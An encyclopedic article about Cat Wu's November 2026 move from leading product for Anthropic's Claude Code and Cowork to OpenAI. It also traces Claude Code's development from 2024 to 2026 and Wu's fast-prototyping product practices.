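# Cat Wu's move from Anthropic's Claude Code to OpenAI, November 2026

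## What happened in November 2026

Catherine "Cat" Wu led product at Anthropic for Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, and Claude Cowork, its tool for other kinds of office work. On November 3, 2026, she announced that she had left. The next day she said she was joining OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, to lead product management for Core Products, which includes ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. OpenAI confirmed the hire. Wu had been one of the two public faces of Claude Code, along with its creator, Boris Cherny, who stayed at Anthropic. Her move came about two weeks before Anthropic went public.

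Anthropic and OpenAI both train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and sell access to them. Anthropic's models are called Claude, and OpenAI's run ChatGPT. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. The news feed of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (2024) mentioned this in August 2024, when it reported that John Schulman had just left OpenAI, which he co-founded, for Anthropic. Wu joined Anthropic the same month, from a venture capital firm.

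Wu worked on AI agents and will continue to do so. An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools to finish a task, whereas a chatbot only answers questions in text. The user states a goal, and the model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. This repeats until the model marks the task complete or the user steps in.

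A coding agent runs that loop inside a programmer's project, where it reads, writes, runs and tests code. If a program crashes every February 29, for example, the agent can search the project for the code that handles dates, change a few lines, run the tests, and try again if one fails. Claude Code and Codex are both coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a research preview (an early version that its maker says is unfinished).

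### The farewell

Wu made both announcements on X. In the first, she wrote that Friday, October 30, had been her last working day, according to *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code负责人宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技). Much of the post was about how Claude Code had changed. In the early days, users had to approve most of its actions by hand and used it mainly to answer questions and write tests. By the time she left, Claude could migrate large codebases to new languages or frameworks and develop new products.

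*Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*, from the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), also translated Wu's account of how she came to Claude Code. Two years earlier, when it was a small internal project, she asked it to build a reinforcement learning environment, a scored practice task on which a model learns by trial and error. She spent dozens of hours steering it and wrote none of the code herself. It worked, she was hooked, and she joined the team.

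*Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, an article on the business site TMTPost (钛媒体), discussed Wu's post alongside the farewells of two Claude Code colleagues who had left in late October. All three spoke well of Anthropic. None gave a specific reason for leaving, though Wu wrote that the timing of share sales had played no part in her decision.

Someone asked under the post whether she would now take her six months off. She replied "post agi!", meaning after artificial general intelligence, the industry's loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In *刚刚，Claude Code产品一姐加入OpenAI*, an article for the technology site Zhidongxi, 王 (2026) interpreted the reply in hindsight as a clue to what came next. It could equally have been a joke, though it did suggest that she wasn't planning a long holiday.

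### The job at OpenAI

In the second post, Wu named her new role and said she would be working with Thibault Sottiaux, known as Tibo, who leads Core Products. An OpenAI spokesperson gave further details, which Business Insider published and the Chinese press relayed. Wu reports to Sottiaux and works with Nick Turley on business products and Ashley Alexander on consumer products. Turley and Alexander have divided their duties this way since a reorganisation in May 2026.

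Product management means deciding what a product should do, for whom and in what order, and judging whether it works. Product managers usually do not write the software or manage the engineers who do. Their influence comes from setting priorities. For a coding agent, that can mean choosing which actions the agent may take without asking, or whether to release a feature that works only most of the time. It can also mean deciding whether to focus the next month's work on professional programmers or on people who have never typed a command.

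Some coverage obscured the nature of Wu's new job. *前Claude Code产品负责人宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), from the news outlet Jiemian (界面), gave the full title, head of product management for Core Products. But 王 and 信報 both described Wu as taking charge of managing core products. The two phrases differ by only a couple of characters in Chinese, and the shorter one sounds like control of the whole portfolio.

Three weeks later, *Claude Code 灵魂人物，开始反思 Vibe Coding 的未来了* (2026), from the technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr), went further, reporting that Wu directly manages ChatGPT, Codex and the interface through which outside developers use OpenAI's models. OpenAI has not confirmed this. 钛媒体 noted on the day after the announcement in the United States that the company had not disclosed which products she would handle. OpenAI combined the three products 爱范儿 listed under Sottiaux in May, so the outlet may have credited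 Wu with everything in the group. The reporting line suggests a narrower role. Sottiaux runs the group, and Turley and Alexander already lead the business and consumer sides. A head of product management who works with both of them could have a lot of say over what gets built without running any of the three products alone.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, reposted Wu's announcement with a welcome. Sottiaux did the same, then added the joke "CatGPT" in the comments. Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, and Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o-series models, also congratulated her.

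### The reasons she gave

Wu's explanation was short and entirely about OpenAI. According to *OpenAI挖走Claude Code核心操盘手！前产品负责人Cat Wu正式加盟* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 快科技, she wrote that she greatly admired the company. She credited it with showing the world that scaling works, meaning that models become more capable as developers train them with more computing power and data. She also credited it with bringing AI to more than a billion people and holding to the belief that good products are central to its mission.

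She then said she hoped to build agents that support individuals and teams while users keep control, so that people have more time for the work and the life they love. This follows 凤凰网科技's translation, and 钛媒体 also says users stay in control. 信報 translated the sentence more loosely, as agents that escort and protect, and left out the idea of control. The two closer translations fit the rest of what Wu has written about agents.

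Of these reasons, reach best explains why she would choose OpenAI in particular. Anthropic also scales up its models and makes agents, and Wu had spent two years there working on how people direct them, but it could not offer ChatGPT's audience of a billion people. Few of those people were using OpenAI's agents when she arrived. At its developer conference on September 29, OpenAI put the combined weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work at more than 35 million, according to 钛媒体, or about one for every thirty people in ChatGPT's audience. Wu's work is turning agents into products that people adopt, so the number of people not yet using them may have attracted her as much as the size of the audience, although she did not put it that way.

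The aim of keeping users in control is slightly at odds with her farewell, in which she measured Claude Code's progress partly by how far it had moved on from having a person approve nearly every step. An agent that asks for approval less often saves people time, which she also wants, but it gives them fewer chances to say no. She doesn't explain in either post how an agent could save time and still keep users in control.

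These were also public remarks to new colleagues, and people rarely air grievances or discuss money in that setting. The post is good evidence of what Wu admires about OpenAI but much weaker evidence of why she left Anthropic. She had resigned from Anthropic once before, in 2025, and spent about two weeks at the coding company Cursor.

### One day or two

Accounts of the timing disagree, mostly because Beijing is sixteen hours ahead of California in November. 凤凰网科技 put the farewell on November 3 and news of the hire on November 5, Beijing time. Those dates are two days apart, although the story's headline gives the gap as one day. 信報 used Hong Kong dates throughout and placed the posts on November 4 and 5.

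新浪财经's *前Anthropic Claude Code产品负责人吴凯特* (2026), a one-line newsflash from the finance desk of the portal Sina, went out at 9:13 a.m. on November 5 in Beijing, which was 5:13 p.m. on November 4 in San Francisco. Wu had therefore announced her new job by then. Her farewell post can date from both November 3 in California and November 4 in Hong Kong only if she posted it after 8 a.m. Pacific time. The two posts were thus at most about 33 hours apart and fell on consecutive days in the United States.

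Two other accounts are wrong. 王 wrote that Wu had said Friday would be her last day at Anthropic, which would mean that she announced a job with a competitor while still on staff, but that Friday had already passed. 吕 (2026), in *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地*, from the business news outlet Yicai, correctly dated the OpenAI announcement to November 4, local time, but reported the departure and the hire as news of the same day.

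OpenAI also announced on November 4 that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, a startup founded in 2023 that had raised about $24 million. It did not disclose the price. Pierre's main product stores code for AI agents using Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their work and combine them. Git hosting services developed around people, who might submit changes a few times a day. One developer can now run several agents at once, each making its own changes, and the limits and review steps that suited people start to slow the work. 吕 treated the two announcements as a pair, with Pierre bringing Codex infrastructure and Wu bringing product experience. That reasonably describes what OpenAI gained, but there is no public evidence that the company planned them together.

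### What is not public

Several headlines said OpenAI had poached Wu, which implies that OpenAI made the first move. 爱范儿 described Sottiaux as spending November working through the core of the Claude Code team as if reading names from a contact list. But 钛媒体 reported that nothing was publicly known about whether OpenAI had approached Wu, how long the two sides had talked, or what salary and equity she received.

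Five days after her last day at Anthropic, two of them a weekend, Wu announced that she was joining OpenAI. Companies seldom settle a senior appointment, with its title and reporting line, that quickly, so she and OpenAI had probably begun talking while she still worked at Anthropic. That would be ordinary for someone changing jobs, and the dates don't show which side started the talks.

Nearly everything reported about the appointment comes from Wu's own posts or from what OpenAI told Business Insider, so the number of reports adds less certainty than it would if they had separate sources. Wu named her role and Sottiaux, but only OpenAI described the reporting line and the work with Turley and Alexander. Neither Wu nor OpenAI gave the terms of her hiring or said which products she will run.

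## How Claude Code became a product, 2024 to 2026

Wu worked as an engineer and investor before becoming a product manager. According to 王, she studied computer science at Princeton from 2013 to 2017, with an exchange at ETH Zurich, and built a shared online whiteboard called Scratchwork with classmates. She spent a year in a technical job at YouTube, then joined Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, as an early product engineer. In 2020 she moved to Dagster, a startup whose software manages flows of data, where she led engineering and worked on its commercial product, Dagster Cloud. From October 2021 she was a partner at the venture capital firm Index Ventures, where she invested in business software, developer tools and AI startups. Anthropic hired her as a product manager for research in August 2024, before Claude Code existed.

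Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code, arrived a month later. He had spent almost seven years at Meta and risen to principal engineer, responsible for Instagram's server architecture and code quality, according to 虎嗅's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026). He had also written a textbook on the programming language TypeScript. He joined Anthropic Labs, a small group for experimental products that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann had started that January.

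### Cherny's prototype

Anthropic published an oral history of the product, *The making of Claude Code*, on July 7, 2026. It is the company's account of its own success, compiled from employees' and early users' memories, though many of those memories are of things that did not work. 字母榜's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026) retells the oral history at length.

Cherny could build on earlier work at Anthropic. Its researchers had been teaching models to program since 2021, and by 2023 they had connected one to bash, a program that runs typed commands, so that it could run code and read the result. Dawn Drain, one of the researchers, spent what she called an embarrassingly long time teaching Claude to write diffs, which list the lines a change removes and adds. With a diff, a model can change three lines of a long file without rewriting the whole file.

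The researchers also had a tool called clide. It was slow to start, and users had to type long, obscure commands. Drain once used it to answer a question about a folder too large for a model to read in one go. It ran a hundred copies of Claude Haiku, a small model, on the folder in parallel and collected their answers. Cherny learned about clide when a colleague, Adam Wolff, told him he should have used it for a small code change he had written by hand. He pasted in the description of the problem, and clide produced the complete change, five to ten lines long, which he had never seen a tool do.

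Cherny's first plan at Labs was a program that would check code for mistakes, but Mann told him to try something bigger. Cherny had barely used Anthropic's developer interface, so he began by experimenting with it. After about two days he had a demo, which he named Claude CLI. CLI stands for command-line interface, which the user controls by typing into a terminal, a plain text window. He said in Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* that nobody had asked him to build it.

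Claude CLI had the basic abilities of a coding agent: it could read files, run terminal commands and edit code. Terminal commands also let it do tasks other than coding, as Cherny discovered when he asked the prototype what music he was listening to, although he had given it no music feature. In *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, he recalled that the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a short script that looked up the song in his Mac's music player. 字母榜 says it took a screenshot and read the title from that. Cherny's own account is the better evidence, but in both versions the model answered with general tools.

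Cherny posted a video of the demo on Slack, the company's internal chat service, and got two or three likes. The next day at the office, he found an engineer, Robert Boyce, using Claude CLI to write code. Cherny started working on it at weekends. By October 2024 it took up nearly all his time, and every week he asked the head of engineering at Labs for more people. Sid Bidasaria became the second engineer on the project.

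### How Wu joined

Wu was one of the few people who took to the demo early. Her first big project with it was the reinforcement learning environment she later mentioned in her farewell. This was a hard test for a two-day-old idea, because the task, the place where a model attempts it and the program that scores the attempt all have to fit together, and a scoring mistake can teach a model the wrong thing.

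She got working software without writing any code, which few people in 2024 would have expected, but it took dozens of hours and she had to keep redirecting the tool. She also knew enough programming to tell when it had gone wrong. Someone without her background might have given up or accepted a broken result. According to 王, she also used early versions to build a tool for analysing user feedback and to set up tests of models.

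Wu sent Cherny long messages about the prototype's bugs and missing features. He often replied that he had already fixed the bug or added the feature. According to 钛媒体's retelling of the oral history, she became one of the tool's most active users inside Anthropic, and he eventually asked whether she wanted to join the team. She did so sometime between autumn 2024 and the public launch the following February. *How Claude Code is built* (2025), a newsletter article based on interviews with the team, describes her as the founding product manager and Cherny as the founding engineer.

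The invitation fairly reflects who did what at the beginning. Cherny had the prototype working before Wu had any formal connection with it, and the research he relied on was older still. Wu contributed the experience of using it heavily for a real job, along with frequent complaints. Both were valuable because Cherny himself said he did not fully understand what he had made.

The team stayed small, partly by choice. Cherny wanted to expand quickly, but Wolff, who became its first manager, thought that more people would bring more meetings and more elaborate designs. Cherny later agreed that staying small had helped. The project was approved in December 2024, and six or seven people spent a final two-week push building the login process and a way for users to report problems. Cherny had already added automatic updates, so the team could fix a fault and have the new version on a user's machine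 within minutes. They were also using Claude Code to develop Claude Code, so each improvement made the next one a little quicker.

Anthropic might not have released Claude Code. *The Accidental Revolution* quotes Cherny recalling that the team had thought it might be the company's "secret sauce". The case for secrecy grew stronger as more of Anthropic's engineers started using it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to use it, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026).

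### A lukewarm launch

Outside testers were less impressed than Anthropic's engineers. Wu remembered that many thought the idea was cool but the product was full of bugs. The team kept to its schedule anyway and released the product in February 2025 as a research preview. It also changed the name from Claude CLI to Claude Code, which Alex Isken in product marketing had suggested.

Opinions varied widely after the release. Austin Ray, an engineer at the financial software company Ramp, decided within five minutes that Claude Code would change everything, and went from desk to desk getting colleagues to install it. He soon held weekly feedback meetings with Cherny and Wu. Jarred Sumner, who founded Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, asked Claude Code to add compression to one kind of network connection. Its first attempts were poor, but it succeeded after several rounds of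 correction, and Sumner changed his project's priorities to make it easier for Claude Code to work on.

Tristan Hume, who worked on performance at Anthropic, could use early Claude Code only for very limited tasks. Sumner had been able to give it the published standard for the feature he wanted, but Hume's work involved code for specialised chips that had no public documentation. The work also required a lot of background knowledge, and Claude Code was then bad at investigating and learning as it went.

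Cherny said in *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic* that early versions made errors or got stuck in expensive loops, and that Anthropic had designed the product for the models it expected to have later. Mann gave rough numbers for the same approach: a product that works 20 or 30 percent of the time may work 80 percent of the time with the next model and more than 90 percent with the one after that. The approach is risky because the first users get a product that fails most of the time, and the next model may not improve as the team expected.

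Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, when it also released the improved Claude 4 models. Users could now connect the tool to their usual code editors and have it handle tasks on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and review code. 字母榜 treats Claude 4 as the turning point and the product's design as secondary until then. That is plausible, but the general release, the new connections and the new models arrived together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Wu's own contribution is also hard to isolate, because the main component of the product she managed, the model, kept getting better through other people's work.

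For the rest of 2025 the team focused on longer tasks and on letting users return to an earlier state when a task went wrong. It also moved Claude Code beyond the terminal, which puts off people who have never used one. Anthony Morris created a desktop version with ordinary windows and buttons, and in April 2026 he announced a redesign that made it easier to run several tasks at once.

The web version runs each session on a remote computer, so the user can start a task and walk away. A task running in a laptop's terminal stops when the owner shuts the lid. The programmer Simon Willison, who live-blogged a May 2026 developer event where Wu and Cherny both spoke, wrote that he used the web version on his phone and did not have to leave a laptop open.

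Fortune (2026) reported that customers had been using Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a separate, friendlier version for people who did not program but wanted to do such work. Wu took on Cowork as well.

### Who did what

In the usual description of the partnership, given by 钛媒体, Wu looked after product direction and Cherny the engineering. TechCrunch told Wu in a May 2026 interview that people called the pair Anthropic's Batman and Robin.

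In practice, Cherny's and Wu's roles were less clearly divided. Cherny set the vision for the product three to six months ahead, according to *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else*, a summary of a podcast interview with Wu. He also wrote code very quickly. 王 credits Wu and her team with the product's road map and the overall structure of its features. The two accounts are compatible if Cherny had more say in what Claude Code should become, and Wu had more say in what to build next to get there and when it was ready for customers. That would fit their titles, since Cherny was head of Claude Code and Wu was its head of product.

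Headlines that call Wu the soul of Claude Code, or its core operator, give her too much credit for inventing it, though "product manager" can understate her role. She was there before the launch, met early customers every week with Cherny, and eventually became responsible for more than one product. Cherny was better known at first. When they appeared on Latent Space's 2025 podcast episode *Claude Code*, one of the hosts, who had known Wu since her time at Dagster, called Cherny a celebrity because strangers had recognised him while they were out getting coffee.

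### Two weeks at Cursor

In the summer of 2025, less than two months after the general release, both of them left for Anysphere. Four MIT classmates founded the startup in 2022, according to Contrary Research. Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. It started from the code of VS Code, Microsoft's popular editor, and added agents that can read a whole project and change many files at once.

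Cherny became chief architect and head of engineering at Anysphere, and Wu became head of product, according to *Anysphere hires Anthropic’s Claude Code leaders amid AI talent race* (2025), which relayed a report in The Information on July 1. About two weeks later they were back at Anthropic. Mascarenhas (2025) broke that news, also for The Information, in *Sources: Anthropic has rehired Boris Cherny and Cat Wu*, and called it a surprising reversal.

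Anysphere was an awkward place for them to go because it was both a customer and a rival of Anthropic. It paid Anthropic when Cursor sent programmers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic earned money as Cursor grew. With Claude Code, Anthropic dealt with programmers directly and could see how they used the product. *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor*, by Sacra, which researches private companies, says that in February 2025 Anthropic went from only supplying Cursor to also competing with it. Sacra adds that Claude Code offered Anthropic a higher profit margin than selling model access to others.

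Each company had leverage over the other. Anthropic set Cursor's price for Claude and could design its models and its own coding agent together. Cursor had the users, and could send their requests to another company's model if Claude became too expensive or fell behind. By hiring Cherny and Wu, Anysphere gained two people who knew better than almost anyone how to build a product around Claude. They also knew what Anthropic, Anysphere's main supplier, planned to do next in Anysphere's market.

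Wu's and Cherny's reasons for leaving and returning are less certain than the dates. Wu was going from product manager of a four-month-old tool to head of product at a company whose whole business was AI coding, and Cherny was going to lead an entire engineering department. The bigger roles may have attracted them, but that is an inference, as is the common assumption that Anthropic won them back with better terms. In two weeks, they could have found the new jobs a poor fit, received an offer from Anthropic, or both.

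Cherny and Wu's return had large consequences for Anthropic, because the desktop redesign, Cowork and most of Claude Code's growth were still to come. If they had stayed at Anysphere, Anthropic would have had to do all of that without the person who built Claude Code or its first product manager, while competing against both. SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026, according to a headline in Stratechery's *Anysphere*.

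When Wu first left Anthropic, in 2025, she and Cherny left and returned together. She had joined Cursor, which needed Anthropic's models, so Anthropic could expect some revenue from what she built there. In 2026 she left alone for OpenAI, which trains its own models, and Anthropic can expect no revenue from her work there.

### From approving edits to delegating migrations

In her farewell, Wu contrasted the early Claude Code, which constantly asked for approval, with a later version that could move a large codebase to a new language. Such migrations are slow, dull work for people, who have to rewrite every part of the program without changing how it behaves. Companies often put them off for years.

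Migrating a program suits an agent better than the size of the job suggests, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Cherny told a startup event in the summer of 2026 that a good assignment needs a goal, limits, a definition of "finished" and a way for the model to check its own work, 虎嗅 reported. A migration can supply all of these. If the old program has thorough tests, the agent can run them against the new version and fix the failures until the tests pass.

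His example was a codebase that Claude rewrote from the programming language Zig to Rust in eleven days, starting from a single prompt. Another rewrite, into Apple's language Swift, had been running for more than two weeks when he spoke, and Claude had begun posting progress reports without being told to. In early 2025, by contrast, Sumner had to correct Claude Code several times before it could add one feature to Bun.

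The head of the product chose these examples, and they do not show how often such attempts fail. The eleven days count only the time the agent ran, not the hours people spent preparing the task or checking and repairing the result. A rewritten program can also pass every test and still go wrong in use, because tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for.

The team's routine work provides better evidence of change. By August 2026, Anthropic was running 20 to 30 automated jobs every day to remove unused code, add missing tests and merge duplicated parts. Claude Code could also coordinate thousands of agents on one task, whereas clide had managed a hundred. Willison (2026) reported in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Claude Tag, an agent people work with in Slack, now accounted for 65 percent of the code changes the team's product engineers merged.

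No person typed the code for Wu's environment in 2024 or for the Rust rewrite, but the two needed human effort at different stages. Wu steered Claude throughout and could catch a mistake soon after Claude made it. Someone who hands over an eleven-day job has to put most of the thought into the instructions and tests beforehand, then judge a codebase they didn't watch being written.

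## How Wu decided what to build at Anthropic

By 2026 Wu could describe a feature to Claude Code and have a rough working version the same afternoon. She thought this should change the order in which a product team works, and explained why in *Product management on the AI exponential*, an essay Anthropic published on its blog on March 19, 2026. Product managers traditionally spent months talking to customers and getting other teams to agree on a detailed specification before anyone wrote code. Wu argued that this no longer made sense for products built on language models, because building was no longer slow and the technology changed substantially during a project.

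Her evidence included figures from METR, a research organisation that rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take skilled people. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could complete software tasks that would take a person about 21 minutes. Sixteen months later, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly 12 hours. Hiller (2026), in *Anthropic PM Reveals How AI Tools Are Reshaping Product Development Cycles*, repeated the usual description of this as a 41-fold increase, though 12 hours is only about 34 times 21 minutes. METR's figures are for tasks that a model completes about half the time, so Opus 4.6 would still fail at many 12-hour tasks. Even so, a team working on a six-month project in that period could easily have designed it around a weakness that had disappeared by the end.

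### From idea to release

Wu encouraged engineers, designers and product managers to spend an occasional afternoon on their own ideas, which she called side quests. The desktop version of Claude Code began this way, as did its to-do lists and its tool for asking users questions. People still wrote specifications, but they gave them to Claude Code straight away to see what it would produce. According to Hiller, the prototype that resulted from one colleague's specification for plugins was nearly ready to release.

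AI Engineering's *Why Traditional PM Assumptions Are Dead* describes how the team showed these prototypes at its stand-ups, the short meetings where programmers usually report progress. A prototype can reveal problems that people miss in a document. For example, everyone may agree that an agent should ask the user when it is unsure, then try it and find that it asks every thirty seconds.

A promising prototype went to Anthropic's staff next. At a conference in July 2026, Wu told Willison that a feature had to reach a set number of active users inside the company, and keep enough of them, before its public release. She did not give the numbers. Keeping users is the harder part, because colleagues will try most new features once. Some early customers also tested features, and Wu wanted their feedback as brutal as possible. In her April interview on Lenny's Podcast, *How Anthropic’s product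 team moves faster than anyone else*, she recommended about five testers whose judgement the team trusts.

Internal use sometimes proved Wu wrong. She saw little point in remote control, which lets someone direct a Claude Code session on their own computer from a phone. She started her own tasks on Anthropic's servers and thought others should too. After the release, many users told her that they plugged in their laptops at night, locked the screens and kept working from the couch. The team then put more effort into the feature.

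Features that passed the internal test usually went out as research previews. The label let the team release unfinished features and change or drop them without breaking a promise. Wu said on the podcast that the time from idea to release had fallen from six months to a month, and sometimes to a day. The team had a permanent "launch room" for coordinating releases and written principles, so people could decide more for themselves. In a post by the podcast's host, Rachitsky, Wu advised teams to find a way to launch features every week and to worry less about agreeing on plans several quarters ahead.

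The "research preview" label is less useful to customers. Willison (2026), in *Live blog*, wondered how a research preview differed from a public beta, the more familiar name for an unfinished release. Customers deciding whether to rely on a feature at work want to know if it will still exist in six months, and they can't tell from either label.

After a release, the team ranked users' complaints and wrote evals (sets of test tasks with a way of scoring the results) for the worst ones. Users disliked it when Claude Code told them it was time to go to sleep, or finished two parts of a five-part job and asked whether to continue. Tests that check only whether the code runs would miss both problems. Wu said on the podcast that ten good evals were a useful start, but she told Willison that even with many more, her team was not completely confident that a change to Claude's instructions had improved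 the product.

She paid much less attention to competitors. In TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Cat Wu says that, in the future, AI will anticipate your needs* (2026), she said that teams that think about their rivals end up permanently a few weeks behind. That is easier to say when the product is already popular, and she and Cherny had left for a competitor the year before.

### Taking features out

Each new model also gave the team a reason to delete things. Claude Code wrote itself a to-do list at the start of a long task, and the team had put reminders to update the list in the system prompt (the instructions sent to the model with every request). Opus 4.6 updated the list without them, so the team removed the reminders. In all, it cut the system prompt by 20 percent for that model.

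By July, the team had cut the prompt by 80 percent for Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who appeared with Wu at the July conference, said that models from the Opus 4 generation had needed plenty of examples, but the newer ones did better without them. Wu cited an instruction to always check changes to a web page by running the program. This was good advice for a redesign but wasted time when the change was a corrected typo, so the team rewrote the instruction to leave more to the model's judgement.

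Older Claude models still got the long prompt, so the team had to maintain different instructions for different models, which undid some of the simplification.

The team also removed Claude Code's dedicated tools for searching files, because Claude could search with ordinary terminal commands. It kept the file-editing tool, although Claude could also edit files from the terminal, because the tool let Claude Code show each proposed change for approval in a clear window, which new users liked. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a 2025 conference talk, Wolff called this kind of removal "unshipping" and considered it as important as using the product internally.

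### Building before the model is ready

Like Cherny with the first Claude Code, Wu had her team build features that current models could not yet run well. On the podcast, she advised making the prototype anyway, finding out where it fails, and swapping in the next model when it arrives. One example was automated code review, which the team tried repeatedly before newer models made it reliable, according to *Cat Wu on AI Product*, a set of notes on the interview.

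Even then, the team took more than six months to hand much of the reviewing over to Claude. At first, people checked every change. They stopped checking changes to certain files once Claude had caught all the problems there, but they still reviewed the most important parts of the program themselves. If a bad change caused an incident, the team added it to the evals, so that a later version of the reviewer would have to catch it.

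Wu had to decide how far ahead to build. "It is very hard to be the right amount of AGI-pilled," she said on Lenny's Podcast, using industry slang for being convinced that extremely capable AI is coming soon. A product manager who is not convinced enough will spend months working around weaknesses that are about to disappear, and one who is too convinced will release something that does not work. Quick prototypes make being too convinced less damaging, as long as the team is willing to leave them unreleased.

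### The Excalidraw test

To see how far the models had come, Wu asked each new one to add a table tool to Excalidraw, an open-source program for drawing on a shared online whiteboard. Users had been asking for tables for a long time. The job is harder than drawing a grid because a table has to move, resize and take on colours like everything else in the program, so an agent must first work out how the existing tools do this. Anyone can judge the result by trying to draw a table.

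She demonstrated the test on stage when Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025. *From Cat Wu* (2026) is a transcript of the demonstration. She asked Claude Code for a table with custom dimensions that users could resize by dragging and style like other Excalidraw objects. It made a to-do list, explored the code and began editing, with permission to change files and run tests without asking each time. It worked for 90 minutes, writing its own tests and making corrections until they passed, though the audience saw a sped-up version.

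Wu then made a three-by-three table. She moved it, resized it, changed its border and colour, and typed in the cells, and all of it worked. She did not try undoing a change or having two people edit the table at once, so the demonstration showed a convincing first version but not whether Excalidraw's developers could have released it as it was.

Ten months later, she described the results across several models. *Anthropic's Head of Claude Code Product*, a summary of her essay, reports that early models failed unpredictably and the latest succeeded in one attempt. The stage demonstration had also needed only one prompt, but it was a single recorded run, which an unreliable model can still get right. Reliability was the more useful improvement because a team can plan around a feature when the agent nearly always succeeds. If it succeeds one time in three, somebody has to check every result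 and redo most of them.

Repeating the same request helps a team notice such a change, and how a model fails can guide what to build next. If the table appears but will not resize, the team might give the agent a better way to try out the program. If the agent never finds the right files, it may need help searching. The comparison is imperfect because Claude Code was improving along with the models. One drawing program also cannot represent all software, so the team needed its larger collection of evals.

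### Cowork and Claude Tag

Anthropic extended this approach beyond programming after noticing that some of its own employees were using Claude Code to organise their receipts. *The New Bottleneck in Product Development* (2026), an article from the training organisation Scrum.org, reports that Anthropic built Claude Cowork, which came out in January 2026, within 10 to 14 days of spotting the need. That excludes the year or more of work that had already gone into Claude Code.

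People use Cowork to make slide decks, write briefings or tidy an inbox. Wu used it herself for email, travel bookings and searching Slack messages. It is unclear from accounts of how quickly Cowork was built how much of the original idea was hers. 钛媒体 reported that Anthropic combined Cowork with Claude's ordinary chat in September 2026.

Office work is harder to test than code. A program can check whether a function returns the right number, but no comparable test can check whether a briefing leaves out a fact the boss will ask about. Wu advised people who automate such tasks to keep correcting the agent until it gets them right every time. Getting from 95 to 100 percent accuracy matters because someone who expects one bad result in twenty still has to read all twenty.

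Claude Tag came next, and Wu told Willison in July that it had launched the week before. It works in Slack, where a whole team can give instructions to the same agent and see what it does. It can also follow a standing request, such as fixing every bug reported in a channel, and it remembers preferences that anyone there has given it. 钛媒体 credits Wu with helping to develop it and other agent products.

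Wu described how a team might use Claude Tag to develop a new feature for Cowork. She would suggest the idea in a channel and have Claude Tag build a first version and record a video of it working. A designer would ask for changes, then an engineer would finish the job, all in the same conversation. Marketing staff also used Claude Tag to ask how a feature worked without having to find a programmer.

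Claude Tag accounted for 65 percent of the product engineers' merged changes, but its share of the difficult work was probably smaller, because Wu still recommended Claude Code for the most complex tasks and Claude Tag for jobs like routine bug reports. Claude Tag suits Anthropic's way of working unusually well. Wu said that it works best when most of a company's Slack channels are public, because it can search them for background. A law firm that keeps each client's business in a private channel would get less from it.

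### Agents that act before users ask

Wu expected agents to need even less prompting in future. In an interview with TechCrunch at Anthropic's developer conference in May 2026, she predicted that Claude would learn what a person works on and set up some automations without being asked. NDTV's *In The Future, AI Will Anticipate Your Needs Before You Know Them* reported from the same interview that people already used AI for repetitive tasks but had to think of the automation and describe it.

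Suppose somebody writes a sales summary every Monday. They can ask an ordinary agent for it each week, or give a standing instruction once and receive it every Monday. Wu forecast that the agent would notice the habit and arrange the summary itself.

Claude Tag partly did this less than two months later. It could respond to each new bug report without a fresh request, but somebody still had to tell it to watch the channel. The remaining step is harder, because people do not always want help with things they do regularly. A manager might write the Monday summary to keep track of the business, in which case an agent that took it over would save an hour but defeat its purpose. An internal test of who keeps using a feature could catch some of these mistakes, though people do not always switch off things they have stopped reading.

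### What the speed cost

Wu said on the podcast that she wanted to remove every barrier to releasing things, but some of those barriers catch mistakes. Claude Code's source code had leaked before the interview, and she attributed the leak to human error. She may well be right, and slow companies have leaks too. But a release process is partly meant to stop one person's error from reaching the public, so the team could still have removed too much of it.

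Quick changes can also confuse customers. In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (2026), Willison reported that Anthropic had changed its pricing page without an announcement but left another page about its plans unchanged. Anthropic reversed the change the same day. There is no sign that Wu made that decision, but it illustrates a limit to fast experiments, because programmers can ignore an odd new button more easily than a hint that their main tool may soon cost much more.

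Wu advised using plenty of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for usage, while working out what a product could do. "You can always bring costs down later as cheaper models catch up," she wrote, as quoted by Hiller. The podcast interview also covered Anthropic's limits on using Claude subscriptions through other companies' tools. A subscription brings in the same amount each month whether the customer asks ten questions or runs agents all day, so a company that encourages heavy use may later have to restrict it.

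The next model is not always better, either. In *Better Models*, Willison (2026) described a problem that the programmer Armin Ronacher had found with Pi, a coding agent from outside Anthropic. When Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 asked to edit a file, they sometimes added invented fields to the request. The edits were usually correct, but Pi rejected the requests because they did not match the required format. Older Claude models did not have this problem. Wu's team ran its evals on each new model before putting it into Claude Code, but this protects Anthropic's own product better than products built by others.

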